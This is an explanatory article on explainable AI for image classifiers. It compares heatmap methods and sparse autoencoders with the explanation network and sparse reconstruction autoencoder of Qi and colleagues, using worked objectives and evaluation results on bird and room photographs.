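# Explainable neural networks and sparse autoencoders for classification tasks that are hard for humans

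## Opaque classifiers and what counts as an explanation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some can separate categories that most people cannot tell apart. Part of the field of explainable AI tries to extract what these networks have learned in a form that a person can see and use.

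A classification task can be hard only for novices, or hard for experts too. Novices struggle to tell similar species of gull apart, but experienced birdwatchers can do it, and field guides list the marks they use. In contrast, not even eye specialists knew that it was possible to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. An explanation of the gull classifier can therefore be checked against a field guide, while an explanation of the retina classifier has to be tested on new photographs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) similarly relates the purpose of explanations to how AI compares with people: where AI is weaker, explanations help researchers find its failures; where the two are about equal, they help users decide how far to trust it; and where AI is much stronger, they become a way for a machine to teach people.

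### From pixels to logits

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). After dozens of layers, the picture has become a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, each the output of one unit. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) tries to explain a bird classifier in which one late layer holds 4,096 such numbers.

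The last layer turns the vector into one score per class, called a logit. For each class, it multiplies every number in the vector by a weight specific to that class, adds up the products and adds a constant. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 12, 10 and 3 for three gull species become probabilities of about 88, 12 and 0.01 percent.

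A weighted sum is hard to interpret when it has too many terms. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) examined ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Its last layer weighs 2,048 features for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With all its features, the network classified 74 percent of the images correctly. Accuracy fell to 58 percent when the researchers kept only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and to 55 percent when they removed those ten and kept the rest. A list of the ten most important features therefore omits much of what the network uses, and the network can classify many images correctly without them. The researchers also showed online workers five of the features behind a class, with their weights, and asked which of three images the network would score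 highest for that class. The workers were right only 36 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

Longer lists of units don't work either. Qi and colleagues used a standard statistical method, the lasso, to pick units from the 4,096-number layer and approximate a bird species' logit as a weighted sum of those units. On new photographs, the approximation was off by 3.7 on average with 8 units per species and by 1.0 with 232. An error of 1.0 may be tolerable, since logits in that network usually lie between 0 and 50, but nobody can keep 232 units in mind while looking at a bird.

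Even a short list would be hard to put into words, because single units tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) summarises a leading explanation, called superposition. A network represents more features than it has units, so the features have to share units.

### What a heatmap leaves out

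The most familiar kind of explanation is the heatmap, an overlay marking the image regions that most influenced a given output. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, is typical. Late in the network there is a stack of coarse maps, each recording how strongly one learned filter responded at each position in the image. Grad-CAM takes the logit y of one class and computes how much it would change if the values in each map A_k changed slightly. The average of that slope over all positions is the map's weight, α_k. The heatmap is then

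ReLU(α_1 A_1 + α_2 A_2 + …),

stretched over the photograph. The ReLU throws away regions that count against the class. In the VGG networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, so small neighbouring marks can easily run together.

Finer grids would help with the blur, but not with the main limitation. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a photograph that a network labelled as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap is brightest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape, or both mattered. In their experience, maps for other birds nearly always highlight the head or upper body too. When they traced the score back through separate units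 of the network, they found that the dotted texture of the plumage contributed most to this prediction.

In a similar case from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian. A heatmap could at best have marked the ox's hide. A method that scores named concepts explained the mistake by attributing more than half of the dalmatian logit to "spotted". Worse, heatmaps for two classes can be nearly identical. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reproduces a picture of a dog for which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight essentially the same pixels.

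Sometimes the location a heatmap highlights is enough to show that a classifier has gone wrong, without identifying any further concept. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the Oregon State University group behind the explanation network, describes a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In some images, a high-resolution heatmap highlighted printed characters in the corner, and the group confirmed that the characters alone could produce the diagnosis.

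A person learning to identify gulls needs a rule that applies to new photographs. A heatmap describes only one image, so the viewer has to guess the rule that connects many of them. A heatmap may not fully explain even its own image, because it shows only one set of regions when several sets could each support the classification. The Oregon State group divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches each and searched for small sets of patches that preserved at least 90 percent of the classifier's confidence. About 30 percent of the photographs had more than one such set, even though two sets could share at most one patch.

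### Autoencoders and sparse autoencoders

The learner needs a small set of features that recur across images and that each stand for one thing. Autoencoders are a common way to look for such features. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input x into a code h, and its decoder turns h back into x̂, an approximation of x. If the code is much shorter than the input, the autoencoder has to compress the input.

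A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. Its code is usually longer than its input, but only a few entries may differ from zero for any one input. The reasoning, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put it, is that a whole collection of images spans a great many concepts while a single image contains few. The input here is normally not the photograph but the vector from some layer of a trained network. In the standard form, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write out, the encoder and decoder are

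h = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vh + c,

where training sets the matrices W and V and the constants b and c. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h_1| + |h_2| + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the total activation, and λ sets its weight.

In a toy example, a layer has four values, x = (3, 1.2, 2.2, 0.9), and the code has eight features. Suppose Wx + b is (−0.4, 3, −1.1, −0.2, 2, −0.9, 1, −0.3). The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving h = (0, 3, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0), so three features are active. Each feature has its own direction in the layer, which is a column of V. If the directions are (1, 0, 0, 0) for feature 2, (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) for feature 5 and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) for feature 7, and c is zero, the reconstruction is x̂ = 3(1, 0, 0, 0) + 2(0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1(0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 2.2, 0.8). The squared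 error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6, so the loss is 0.61.

None of the three features has a name yet. To name a feature, a person looks at the images that activate it most strongly and identifies what they share, such as a red crown or a branch in the background. The autoencoder produces candidate concepts, but researchers have to establish separately whether a candidate makes sense to anybody.

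The toy example also shows a defect of the L1 penalty. Feature 2 reproduces the first number exactly when its activation is 3, but lowering the activation to 2.95 adds only 0.0025 to the error and reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training settles on 2.95, which is too low. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that this shrinkage affects every active feature, so the activations understate how strongly features are present.

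The TopK variant avoids this. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which studied language models, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty from the loss, leaving only the reconstruction error. Their encoder instead keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In the toy example, k = 3 leaves the code unchanged, while k = 2 deletes feature 7 and raises the squared error from 0.01 to 1.17. But a feature that is never among the k largest gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it stays inactive, or "dead". Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of features die. With better initial weights and an extra loss term for dead features, 7 percent died in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features.

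TopK is now a standard choice for image networks, and its results depend heavily on k. Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on several image networks. On one of them, the plain TopK version reconstructed 78 percent of the variation with k at 32 and 84 percent with k at 128. But a score for how similar the images that activate a given feature are fell from 0.35 to 0.16, which means the features were harder to link to one thing.

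Sparse autoencoders appear to find groupings that single units miss. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) checked whether features of the image network DINOv2 matched categories in WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary that places several ImageNet classes under "whale", for example. Of 491,520 autoencoder features from all forty layers, 479 covered a category almost completely, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the network's own 61,440 units. Still, that is only about one feature in a thousand, and the test counted only categories that people had already named.

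The sparse reconstruction autoencoder of Qi and colleagues is easily confused with a sparse autoencoder. Its code has a handful of features, and "sparse" in its name means that it reconstructs only some of the layer's dimensions.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

There are two broad ways to use readable features. One is to leave the original network (the trained, opaque classifier) unchanged and build an explanation afterwards. Heatmaps do this, and so does the explanation network (XNN), a small network that is attached to a layer of the original network and reproduces the original's output from a few features. The other is to build a classifier that has to use readable features to compute its decision, so that the explanation is part of the computation. The simplest example is a concept bottleneck, where the classifier computes its decision only from a layer of features meant to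 be understandable.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than explanations of opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation that always matched the network would make the network unnecessary, so any other explanation must sometimes be wrong, and users cannot tell when. Her stronger objection is that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. For example, a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history may not use race, but because race correlates with both, an explanation based on race could still reproduce most of its predictions.

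The first argument is weaker against an XNN than against a free-standing imitation. An XNN reads a layer inside the original network and cannot run without it, so even a perfect match would not make the network superfluous. The second argument still applies, because a few new features might reproduce a logit using something that only correlates with what the last layers combine. Building a readable classifier instead usually requires a special architecture, extra labels or new training, as Achtibat and colleagues point out, and the result is a different classifier. A readable replacement for an existing retina network may distinguish men from women in a different way, and so may not explain how the original does it.

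Choosing the concepts is also difficult. In the original concept bottlenecks, experts chose them before training. This works for classifying gulls, but it is of little help where no expert knows what to look for. For this reason, Qi and colleagues used no human concepts. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that sparse autoencoders in general are good at finding concepts nobody thought to specify, although simpler methods often beat them at detecting a concept specified in advance.

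### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone presents a few readable features for a gull classifier and reports that they work. That could mean any of three things.

A good explanation could mean a faithful one, which closely matches the original network's outputs whether or not those outputs are correct. A faithful explanation of the X-ray classifier would have to include the printed characters. Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. Qi and colleagues remark that using the logit itself as the single explanatory feature would be perfectly faithful but would explain nothing.

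It could mean that a classifier restricted to readable features is still good at the task. The accuracy gap measures this by subtracting the interpretable classifier's accuracy from the opaque classifier's on the same data. If the opaque classifier gets 90 percent of the gulls right and the interpretable one gets 87 percent, the gap is three points. The comparison is fairest when both use the same underlying network. Rudin doubts that a gap is inevitable and objects to comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of past offences. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

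Calling the features an explanation could also mean that people do better with them than without them, which can be tested in two ways. One test scores people on the true label, such as the gull's species. The other scores them on simulatability, which is how well they can predict the model's output, including its mistakes. The two are easy to confuse when the network is accurate, because a birdwatcher who never errs will correctly predict a 95-percent-accurate network about 95 percent of the time without seeing any explanation. Asking people whether they trust the network can't replace either test, since the Oregon State group repeatedly found that simple heatmaps raised trust but left people no better, and sometimes worse, at predicting the output.

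An explanation that scores well on faithfulness may still not help people understand a classifier. A heatmap produces no output to compare with the network's, so researchers usually measure its faithfulness by deleting the regions it marks as important and recording how far the class score falls. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 participants learn to predict classifiers' outputs, some with heatmaps and some without. None of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted which heatmaps would help the participants, or when.

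## How the sparse reconstruction autoencoder extracts concepts from a classifier

Qi and colleagues wanted to explain a classifier with sentences of the form "A is something because of B, C, and D". Their example is that an animal is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak. Such a sentence gives only a few reasons, and each is a concept that a person can recognise. A deep network combines the outputs of thousands of units, which don't each match a concept that a person can recognise.

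To get reasons that people recognise, researchers can have people label images with attributes such as "red crown" and then work out which attributes account for the network's output. Qi and colleagues deliberately avoided this because they had in mind tasks such as detecting early cancer in scans, where a network may reliably pick up a pattern before any doctor has a concept for it. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives a second reason: people and machines may not reason in the same way, so explaining a network in human concepts could mislead. Qi and colleagues also thought that explanations built on human concepts are easier to read but lose much of their faithfulness. Without human labels, however, the features have no names, and people may not be able to name all of them.

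Qi and Li presented the first version of the sparse reconstruction autoencoder in 2017 at a workshop of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to the workshop's announcement, *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017), the practical usefulness of such methods "still needs to be demonstrated". In May of that year, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had launched a four-year programme on explainable AI, with Oregon State University among its eleven development teams. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the university planned to explain software agents that play a strategy game. The team would train an explanation network for each of an agent's decision networks, and experts would then attach descriptions to the x-features, which nobody could interpret at first. DARPA also funded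 the work on image classifiers, most of which took place between 2017 and early 2019. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the full article by Qi and colleagues in 2021.

### Matching the logit

The explanation network (XNN) reads the vector Z from one layer of the original network. From Z it computes n x-features, E_1 to E_n, and approximates the logit y as a weighted sum:

v_1 E_1 + v_2 E_2 + … + v_n E_n.

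The XNN can in principle take any layer as input, but layers close to the output represent more abstract concepts and make it easier to reproduce the logit with a few features.

Qi and colleagues kept n small in two ways. First, each XNN explains only one class or a handful of classes. For bird classification, they trained a separate XNN for each of 200 species, so one XNN deals only with whether a bird is a goldfinch. Second, the XNN reproduces the logit rather than the probability, because a probability also depends on the other classes. If three species have logits of 12, 10 and 3, raising the second to 12 cuts the first species' probability from 88 to 50 percent without changing its logit.

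The first term of the training objective is the average, over all training images, of the squared difference between the weighted sum and the logit:

(v_1 E_1 + … + v_n E_n − y)².

A single x-feature equal to the logit would satisfy this term perfectly, but the explanation would amount to "this is a goldfinch because its goldfinch score is high". Qi and colleagues call such a solution degenerate. Adding x-features doesn't rule it out, since five copies of the logit, each weighted 0.2, would also satisfy the term. A network that the researchers trained with three x-features on this term alone came close to this, as two of the three were very similar and only one was positive.

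### Reconstructing part of the layer

To get richer x-features, Qi and colleagues added a decoder, a second small network trained to rebuild Z from the x-features. As a simplified example, suppose one unit in the layer responds to golden feathers and another to a red forehead, and the logit is the sum of the two. On one photograph the units output 3 and 1, and on another, where the bird has turned its head, they output 1 and 3. The logit is 4 both times, so a decoder that receives only the logit must produce the same output for both photographs. The best it can do is output 2 for each unit, which is off by 1 every time. If the XNN instead has one x-feature for the feathers and one for the forehead, the decoder can rebuild the values exactly, and the x-features still add up to the logit.

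Rebuilding the whole layer would go too far, however. The layer serves 200 species, and most of what it contains may be irrelevant to goldfinches. An x-feature that helps to rebuild all of it would carry much of that irrelevant information. The sparse reconstruction autoencoder (SRAE) therefore rebuilds only some dimensions of Z. For each dimension k, let Q_k be the average squared reconstruction error over the training images. The second term of the objective is the mean over all dimensions of

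log(1 + q Q_k),

where q is a positive number that the researchers choose.

Suppose q = 1 and the layer has four dimensions. If the decoder rebuilds two dimensions perfectly and the other two badly, with squared errors of (0, 0, 4, 4), the term is (0 + 0 + 1.61 + 1.61) / 4 = 0.80. If it rebuilds all four with squared errors of (2, 2, 2, 2), the term is log 3 = 1.10. The mean squared error is 2 in both cases, so an ordinary autoencoder's objective would not distinguish between them, but the SRAE's objective favours the first.

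This happens because the logarithm flattens out as the error grows. Reducing a dimension's error from 1 to 0 lowers its penalty by 0.69, while reducing it from 4 to 3 lowers the penalty by only 0.22. Training therefore lowers the penalty more by perfecting a dimension that the decoder already rebuilds fairly well than by making the same improvement to one it rebuilds badly. A larger q strengthens this preference. In the two cases compared earlier, the penalties are 0.17 and 0.18 with q = 0.1, and 1.86 and 3.04 with q = 10. Because Q_k is an average over all training images, the decoder rebuilds the same dimensions badly in every image, and training determines which dimensions these are.

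The training objective does not guarantee that the XNN will reconstruct the dimensions that matter for the class. Qi and colleagues argue that it should favour them, because the same few x-features must serve both prediction and reconstruction. Reconstructing irrelevant dimensions would use up capacity needed for the logit, and storing the same information twice would waste capacity needed for reconstruction. This is plausible when capacity is tight, but with five x-features, one could copy the logit while the other four, with weights of zero, reconstructed whichever dimensions were easiest. When the researchers tried more than five x-features for a bird species, some contributed nothing to the logit. They took this as a sign that recognising one species may not require many high-level features, but x-features that served only the decoder would also have contributed nothing to the logit.

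### Keeping the x-features apart

Even with a decoder, two x-features can respond to much the same thing. The third term, the pull-away term, penalises this. Each x-feature's values on all the training images form a vector. The cosine between two such vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if one vector is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if the two features are never active on the same image. The pull-away term is the average squared cosine over all pairs of x-features.

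Suppose two x-features have the values (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) across three images. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. There is only one pair to average over, so the term is 0.5² = 0.25.

The term comes from *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), where it compares the generated images in a batch with one another to stop the generator from repeatedly producing a few similar pictures. Qi and colleagues use it to compare features, each represented by its values across images. The cosine suits both uses because it ignores scale. If the term rewarded plain distance, training could satisfy it by multiplying one of two identical features by a hundred.

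The complete objective is the sum of the three terms:

mean of (v_1 E_1 + … + v_n E_n − y)² + β × mean of log(1 + q Q_k) + η × mean squared cosine.

The constants β and η set how much the reconstruction and pull-away terms count relative to matching the logit. If β is zero, only the pull-away term prevents the x-features from being near-copies of the logit, and a single copy alongside inactive or irrelevant features would satisfy that term. If β is very large, the x-features encode a lot of information irrelevant to the class. An earlier version by Qi and colleagues also penalised large weights in the XNN.

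None of the three terms refers to positions in the image. Qi and colleagues wanted each x-feature to be local, responding to only one part of the bird, and expected reconstruction to encourage this. The pull-away term cannot ensure locality, because it compares the images that activate two features, not the regions they respond to. For example, two x-features active on different photographs could both respond to the head.

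### Two kinds of sparsity

Like an SRAE, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer from learned features, but it usually has more features than the layer has dimensions, with only a few active on any one input. An SRAE has far fewer features than the layer has dimensions, five against 4,096 in the bird experiments. Its objective does not penalize their activations, so all five may be active on every photograph. An SRAE is sparse in that it rebuilds only a sparse subset of the layer's dimensions.

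| | Sparse autoencoder | SRAE |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | usually more than the layer has dimensions | five or seven |
| Active on one image | a few | possibly all |
| Dimensions rebuilt | all | some |
| Uses the logit in training | no | yes |

The difference in the last row affects what a researcher can do with the features. A sparse autoencoder describes whatever is in the layer, whether or not a given class depends on it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the method to an aircraft classifier, notes that a feature's strongest images can look coherent even if the feature doesn't influence the model's output. To test for influence, researchers have to change the feature's activation and observe the output. An x-feature, by contrast, comes with a weight that gives its exact share of the approximated logit. But the weight applies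 only to the XNN's approximation, and the original network may combine different concepts to reach the same logit.

Another drawback of training on one logit at a time is that each class needs its own XNN. Covering 200 bird species takes 200 XNNs with 1,000 x-features in total, while a single sparse autoencoder can serve every class that the layer distinguishes. If two species both have a red crown, their XNNs learn the red crown separately, and the method does not link the two features.

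### A goldfinch in two features

The bird classifier is VGG19, a standard image network that Qi and colleagues adapted to photographs of 200 bird species. The XNN takes the output of VGG19's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units, and passes it through a layer of 800 units, then one of 100, and then the n x-features. For a single species, n is 5. In the user study with gulls and cancer cells, each XNN covered four classes and n was 7. For each species, the researchers trained the XNN on 50 photographs of that species and 8,000 of others, giving the 50 extra weight so that the 8,000 would not dominate the training. The decoder is needed only during training.

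The XNN uses about 3.4 million weights to compute five x-features from the 4,096 units. That is too many for a person to follow how it computes any one x-feature, though a person can follow how the x-features add up to a score. People have to look at photographs to find out what an x-feature stands for.

For a given photograph, x-feature i contributes v_i E_i, its weight times its activation. In one of the researchers' examples, a European goldfinch, the two most important x-features contribute 63.1 and 15.2. The XNN supplies these numbers and a heatmap for each feature, but it doesn't name the features. A person who studies the heatmaps can name the first "golden feathers" and the second "red forehead", and can then give the kind of explanation the researchers wanted, that this is a European goldfinch because of its golden feathers and, to a lesser degree, its red forehead. For a green-tailed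 towhee, an American sparrow, the earlier version by Qi and colleagues gives a much more even split, with contributions of 37.2 for green feathers and 28.5 for a red crown.

The two goldfinch contributions add up to 78.3. Logits in this network usually lie between 0 and 50, so either the score is unusually high or other x-features reduce it. A full explanation would have to include any features that lower the score.

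A few x-features often dominate an explanation. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, counted the x-features needed to account for at least 90 percent of the positive contributions on a photograph. Across twelve bird species, the average ranged from 1.2 for the northern fulmar to 2.9 for the green jay. They list having only a few active x-features per image as a desirable property of an XNN. The objective in the 2021 article has no term that directly rewards this, but the explanations were still short.

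### A heatmap for each x-feature

The heatmaps are made with Excitation Backprop, a method from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016). It starts at one unit, here an x-feature, and divides a total credit of 1 among the units in the layer below. Only units with positive weights receive credit, and each one's share is proportional to its output times its weight. Suppose three units with outputs 2, 1 and 4 feed the x-feature through weights of 0.5, 1 and −0.3. The first two products are 1, so those units each receive half the credit, and the third receives none. The method repeats this division layer by layer, down through the XNN and then VGG19, until the credit forms a map over the photograph.

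Qi and colleagues used a contrastive version, which also runs the first step with the signs of the weights reversed. In the example, all of the reversed credit goes to the third unit, and subtracting it from the ordinary credit gives (0.5, 0.5, −1). The method then passes these values down to the image and discards the regions that end up negative. The subtraction removes regions that would support the feature and its opposite equally. Zhang and colleagues show this with a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The ordinary map for "elephant" did not suppress the zebra, while the contrastive map highlighted the elephant more clearly.

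Each XNN heatmap has its own brightness scale, so a weak contribution can look as bright as a strong one. The researchers therefore print the contribution above each map. They preferred Excitation Backprop to Grad-CAM because its maps were less blurry.

Splitting the explanation into several heatmaps makes each one easier to interpret, especially when an x-feature highlights the same part of the bird across photographs. But a name such as "golden feathers" is still a person's guess, since the x-feature might respond to the wing's pattern as well as, or instead of, its colour.

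The group later came to doubt the heatmaps because Excitation Backprop was not always reliable, according to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*. Other researchers had found that heatmaps of this family tend to highlight conspicuous areas such as strong edges, whether or not the classification depends on them. The method had still scored well on tests of whether a heatmap finds the object in a picture, because the object is usually the most conspicuous thing there. This matters a great deal for an XNN because a heatmap can lead people to give an x-feature the wrong name even when the weighted sum matches the logit almost perfectly. The group concluded that it needed reliable explanations of single images before it could explain a whole class well, and went on to develop new heatmap methods.

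### When one x-feature covers two concepts

Even with perfect heatmaps, no single name would fit some x-features. Male downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head, and females do not. In the XNN that Qi and colleagues trained for this species, one x-feature highlighted the stripes on the body in both sexes. Another highlighted the red spot in males but stripes on the head and body in females.

The group's retrospective explains this with six photographs of one class. Concept A appears in the first three and concept B in the last three, and either is enough to identify the class. A single x-feature that is active whenever A or B is present matches the logit on all six photographs as well as two separate features would. The pull-away term doesn't penalise this merger, since the merged feature need not overlap with any other. Only the reconstruction term could penalise it, and only if some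 dimensions of the layer distinguish A from B and the decoder rebuilds them. These conditions may not hold, since single units often respond to several unrelated things. The group reports that such mergers were common in its experiments.

Concepts that always occur together cause the opposite problem. In its discussion of sparse autoencoders, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. Similarly, if every goldfinch photograph showed both golden feathers and a red forehead to the same degree, those photographs alone would not lead an XNN to separate the two. The 8,000 photographs of other species can help if some of those birds have one mark without the other.

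The objective has no term that rewards an x-feature for representing one thing as people understand it. The group knew of no way to compute this, because distances between images, or between their vectors in a network, are a poor guide to what people regard as one concept. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues therefore gave five annotators the heatmaps of the most important x-features for twelve bird species. The annotators sorted the heatmaps into groups that made sense to them, named the groups, and could leave out any heatmap they found confusing. An explanation then consisted of the group names, with "other" for any heatmap that had none. This procedure can repair a merged x-feature, because an annotator can put the males' red spot and the females' stripes into different groups. The annotators found recognisable concepts in a large fraction of the heatmaps and agreed with one another to a significant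 extent, but Hamidi-Haines and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot recognise some of the concepts that an XNN learns.

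## How closely the explanation network reproduces the classifier: birds and rooms

The SRAE's objective rewards an explanation network for matching the logit and keeping its x-features distinct, but a trained network can still do either poorly. Qi and colleagues checked both with measures that need no human participants. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* explains that tuning such a method can require comparing thousands of settings, far too many for user studies.

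The photographs of 200 bird species come from CUB-200-2011. The test set for each species' XNN contained the 8 to 10 photographs of that species left over from training and 2,000 photographs of other species. The ten kinds of room, including bathrooms, kitchens and offices, come from Places365, a collection of scenes. Each room's XNN was trained on 4,000 photographs of that kind of room and 20,000 others, and tested on about 1,000 of that kind and 4,000 others. The original network was VGG19 for birds and the closely related VGG16 for rooms. Every XNN had five x-features.

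### Four measures

The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the XNN's weighted sum and the logit.

The researchers also counted how many classifications stayed the same when they replaced only one logit with the XNN's output. Suppose a photograph of a robin has a logit of 20 for "robin" and 3 for "goldfinch". If the goldfinch XNN outputs 7, its error is 4, but the label is still "robin".

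The overlap score, O1, uses the correlation between the heatmaps of every pair of x-features. For five x-features, these correlations form a five-by-five table with ones on the diagonal. O1 is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, minus √5. It is 0 if the heatmaps are uncorrelated and 5 − √5, or about 2.76, if they are identical. Unlike the pull-away term, O1 compares the regions that x-features highlight.

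Locality describes how many parts of the bird an x-feature covers. CUB marks up to 15 body parts on each bird, each with a single pixel. Qi and colleagues assigned the heatmap's brightness to the nearest marked part, giving less weight to pixels further away, and treated everything outside the box around the bird as a sixteenth part. They averaged each part's share p over the photographs and computed the entropy

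−(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …).

An x-feature with half its heatmap on the beak and half on the crown has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. Raising e to that power gives a number of parts, in this case two.

### What reconstruction buys and what it costs

Qi and colleagues compared the SRAE with four alternatives. A plain network learned only to match the logit. A stacked autoencoder learned to match the logit and rebuild the whole layer. The lasso picked units directly from the layer. The last alternative was an autoencoder that learned only to rebuild the layer, with no term for the logit. These are the results on test photographs, with locality converted into a number of parts:

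| Method | Birds: logit error | Birds: labels unchanged | Birds: overlap (O1) | Birds: parts covered | Rooms: logit error | Rooms: labels unchanged | Rooms: overlap (O1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 0.17 | 99.99% | 0.66 | 7.2 | 1.03 | 94.8% | 0.23 |
| Plain network | 0.13 | 100.0% | 0.98 | 11.4 | 0.87 | 94.9% | 0.35 |
| Stacked autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.98% | 0.88 | 9.0 | 1.55 | 93.3% | 0.46 |
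| Lasso | 3.79 | 71.5% | 1.21 | 8.2 | 4.34 | 88.6% | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder without the logit | 4.00 | 69.3% | 0.63 | 8.4 | 4.66 | 88.4% | 0.27 |

The plain network matches the logit slightly better than the SRAE, but on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 50, the difference between 0.13 and 0.17 hardly matters. In return for the extra error, the SRAE's heatmaps overlap less and cover fewer parts of the bird. The improvement in overlap is real but modest. An O1 of 0.66 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.4 between two heatmaps, compared with about 0.5 for the plain network. (The lasso's overlap on birds is not comparable, because it used about eight units per species and O1 tends to rise with the number of features.)

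On both birds and rooms, the stacked autoencoder, which rebuilds the whole layer, had a larger logit error and more overlap than the SRAE, which rebuilds only part of it. This fits the argument that full reconstruction fills the x-features with information irrelevant to the class.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction. The alternatives, as Qi and colleagues describe them, have no pull-away term, so that term may account for some of the SRAE's advantage. But the autoencoder without the logit also lacks the term, and on birds its heatmaps overlap less than those of any other method. Reconstruction can evidently limit overlap without the pull-away term.

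For rooms, the researchers measured locality over labelled objects instead of body parts, and the methods scored almost the same. An x-feature covered about 15 kinds of object, and a single heatmap for the whole logit covered about 16. This is partly because the labels include 173 kinds of object, around 15 of which can be found on a bed, so an x-feature that highlights only the bed may still appear to cover many objects.

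### What 99.99 percent leaves open

A high share of unchanged bird labels is easier to achieve than it sounds, because nearly all the test photographs show species other than the goldfinch. Their labels stay the same as long as the goldfinch XNN keeps the goldfinch score below the winning score. If the XNN changed the labels of all ten goldfinches and no other birds, 99.5 percent of labels would still be unchanged.

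The result still holds despite this objection, but in a weaker form. There were roughly 400,000 tests across the 200 species, so if 99.99 percent kept their label, about 40 labels changed, or at most 60 allowing for rounding. Qi and colleagues mention only one or two. Even if all 60 changes affected photographs of the species being explained, at least 96 percent of such photographs would have kept their label.

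The average logit error could hide large errors on a few photographs. If the XNN were off by 10 on each of ten goldfinches, this would add only 0.05 to the average over 2,010 photographs. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues offer more direct evidence from twelve species, with 44 to 60 photographs of each. In eleven species, replacing the network's logit with the XNN's left accuracy on that species unchanged. For the green jay, accuracy rose from 94.7 to 96.5 percent, a difference of one photograph out of 57. Accuracy also matched where the network performed badly, as with common terns, of which it recognised only 65 percent with either logit. However, the main experiment used 50 photographs per species for training, so most of these photographs were probably in the XNNs' training data.

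The room tests are more demanding, since a fifth of the photographs show the room in question. About 260 of the 5,000 test labels changed, so 94.8 percent stayed the same. If all the changed labels belonged to photographs of that room, only 74 percent of those photographs kept their label. With the autoencoder that never learned to match the logit, 88.4 percent of all labels still stayed the same, so many labels evidently survive even a poor approximation of one logit.

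Another limitation is that each test took 199 of the 200 bird logits from the original network. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues describe how 200 XNNs could classify a bird by choosing the class with the highest score, but their test also replaced only one logit at a time. If all 200 were replaced, small errors in two close scores could change the predicted class.

A test that replaces every logit can still mislead if it compares only the winning class. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) showed this in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, using a classifier of everyday objects. They described its last layer exactly, with one direction and one importance per class, and then replaced the importances with random numbers. The altered description still picked the same class as the network for 97.5 percent of images, but matching the network's probabilities would have required moving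 86 percent of the total probability between classes.

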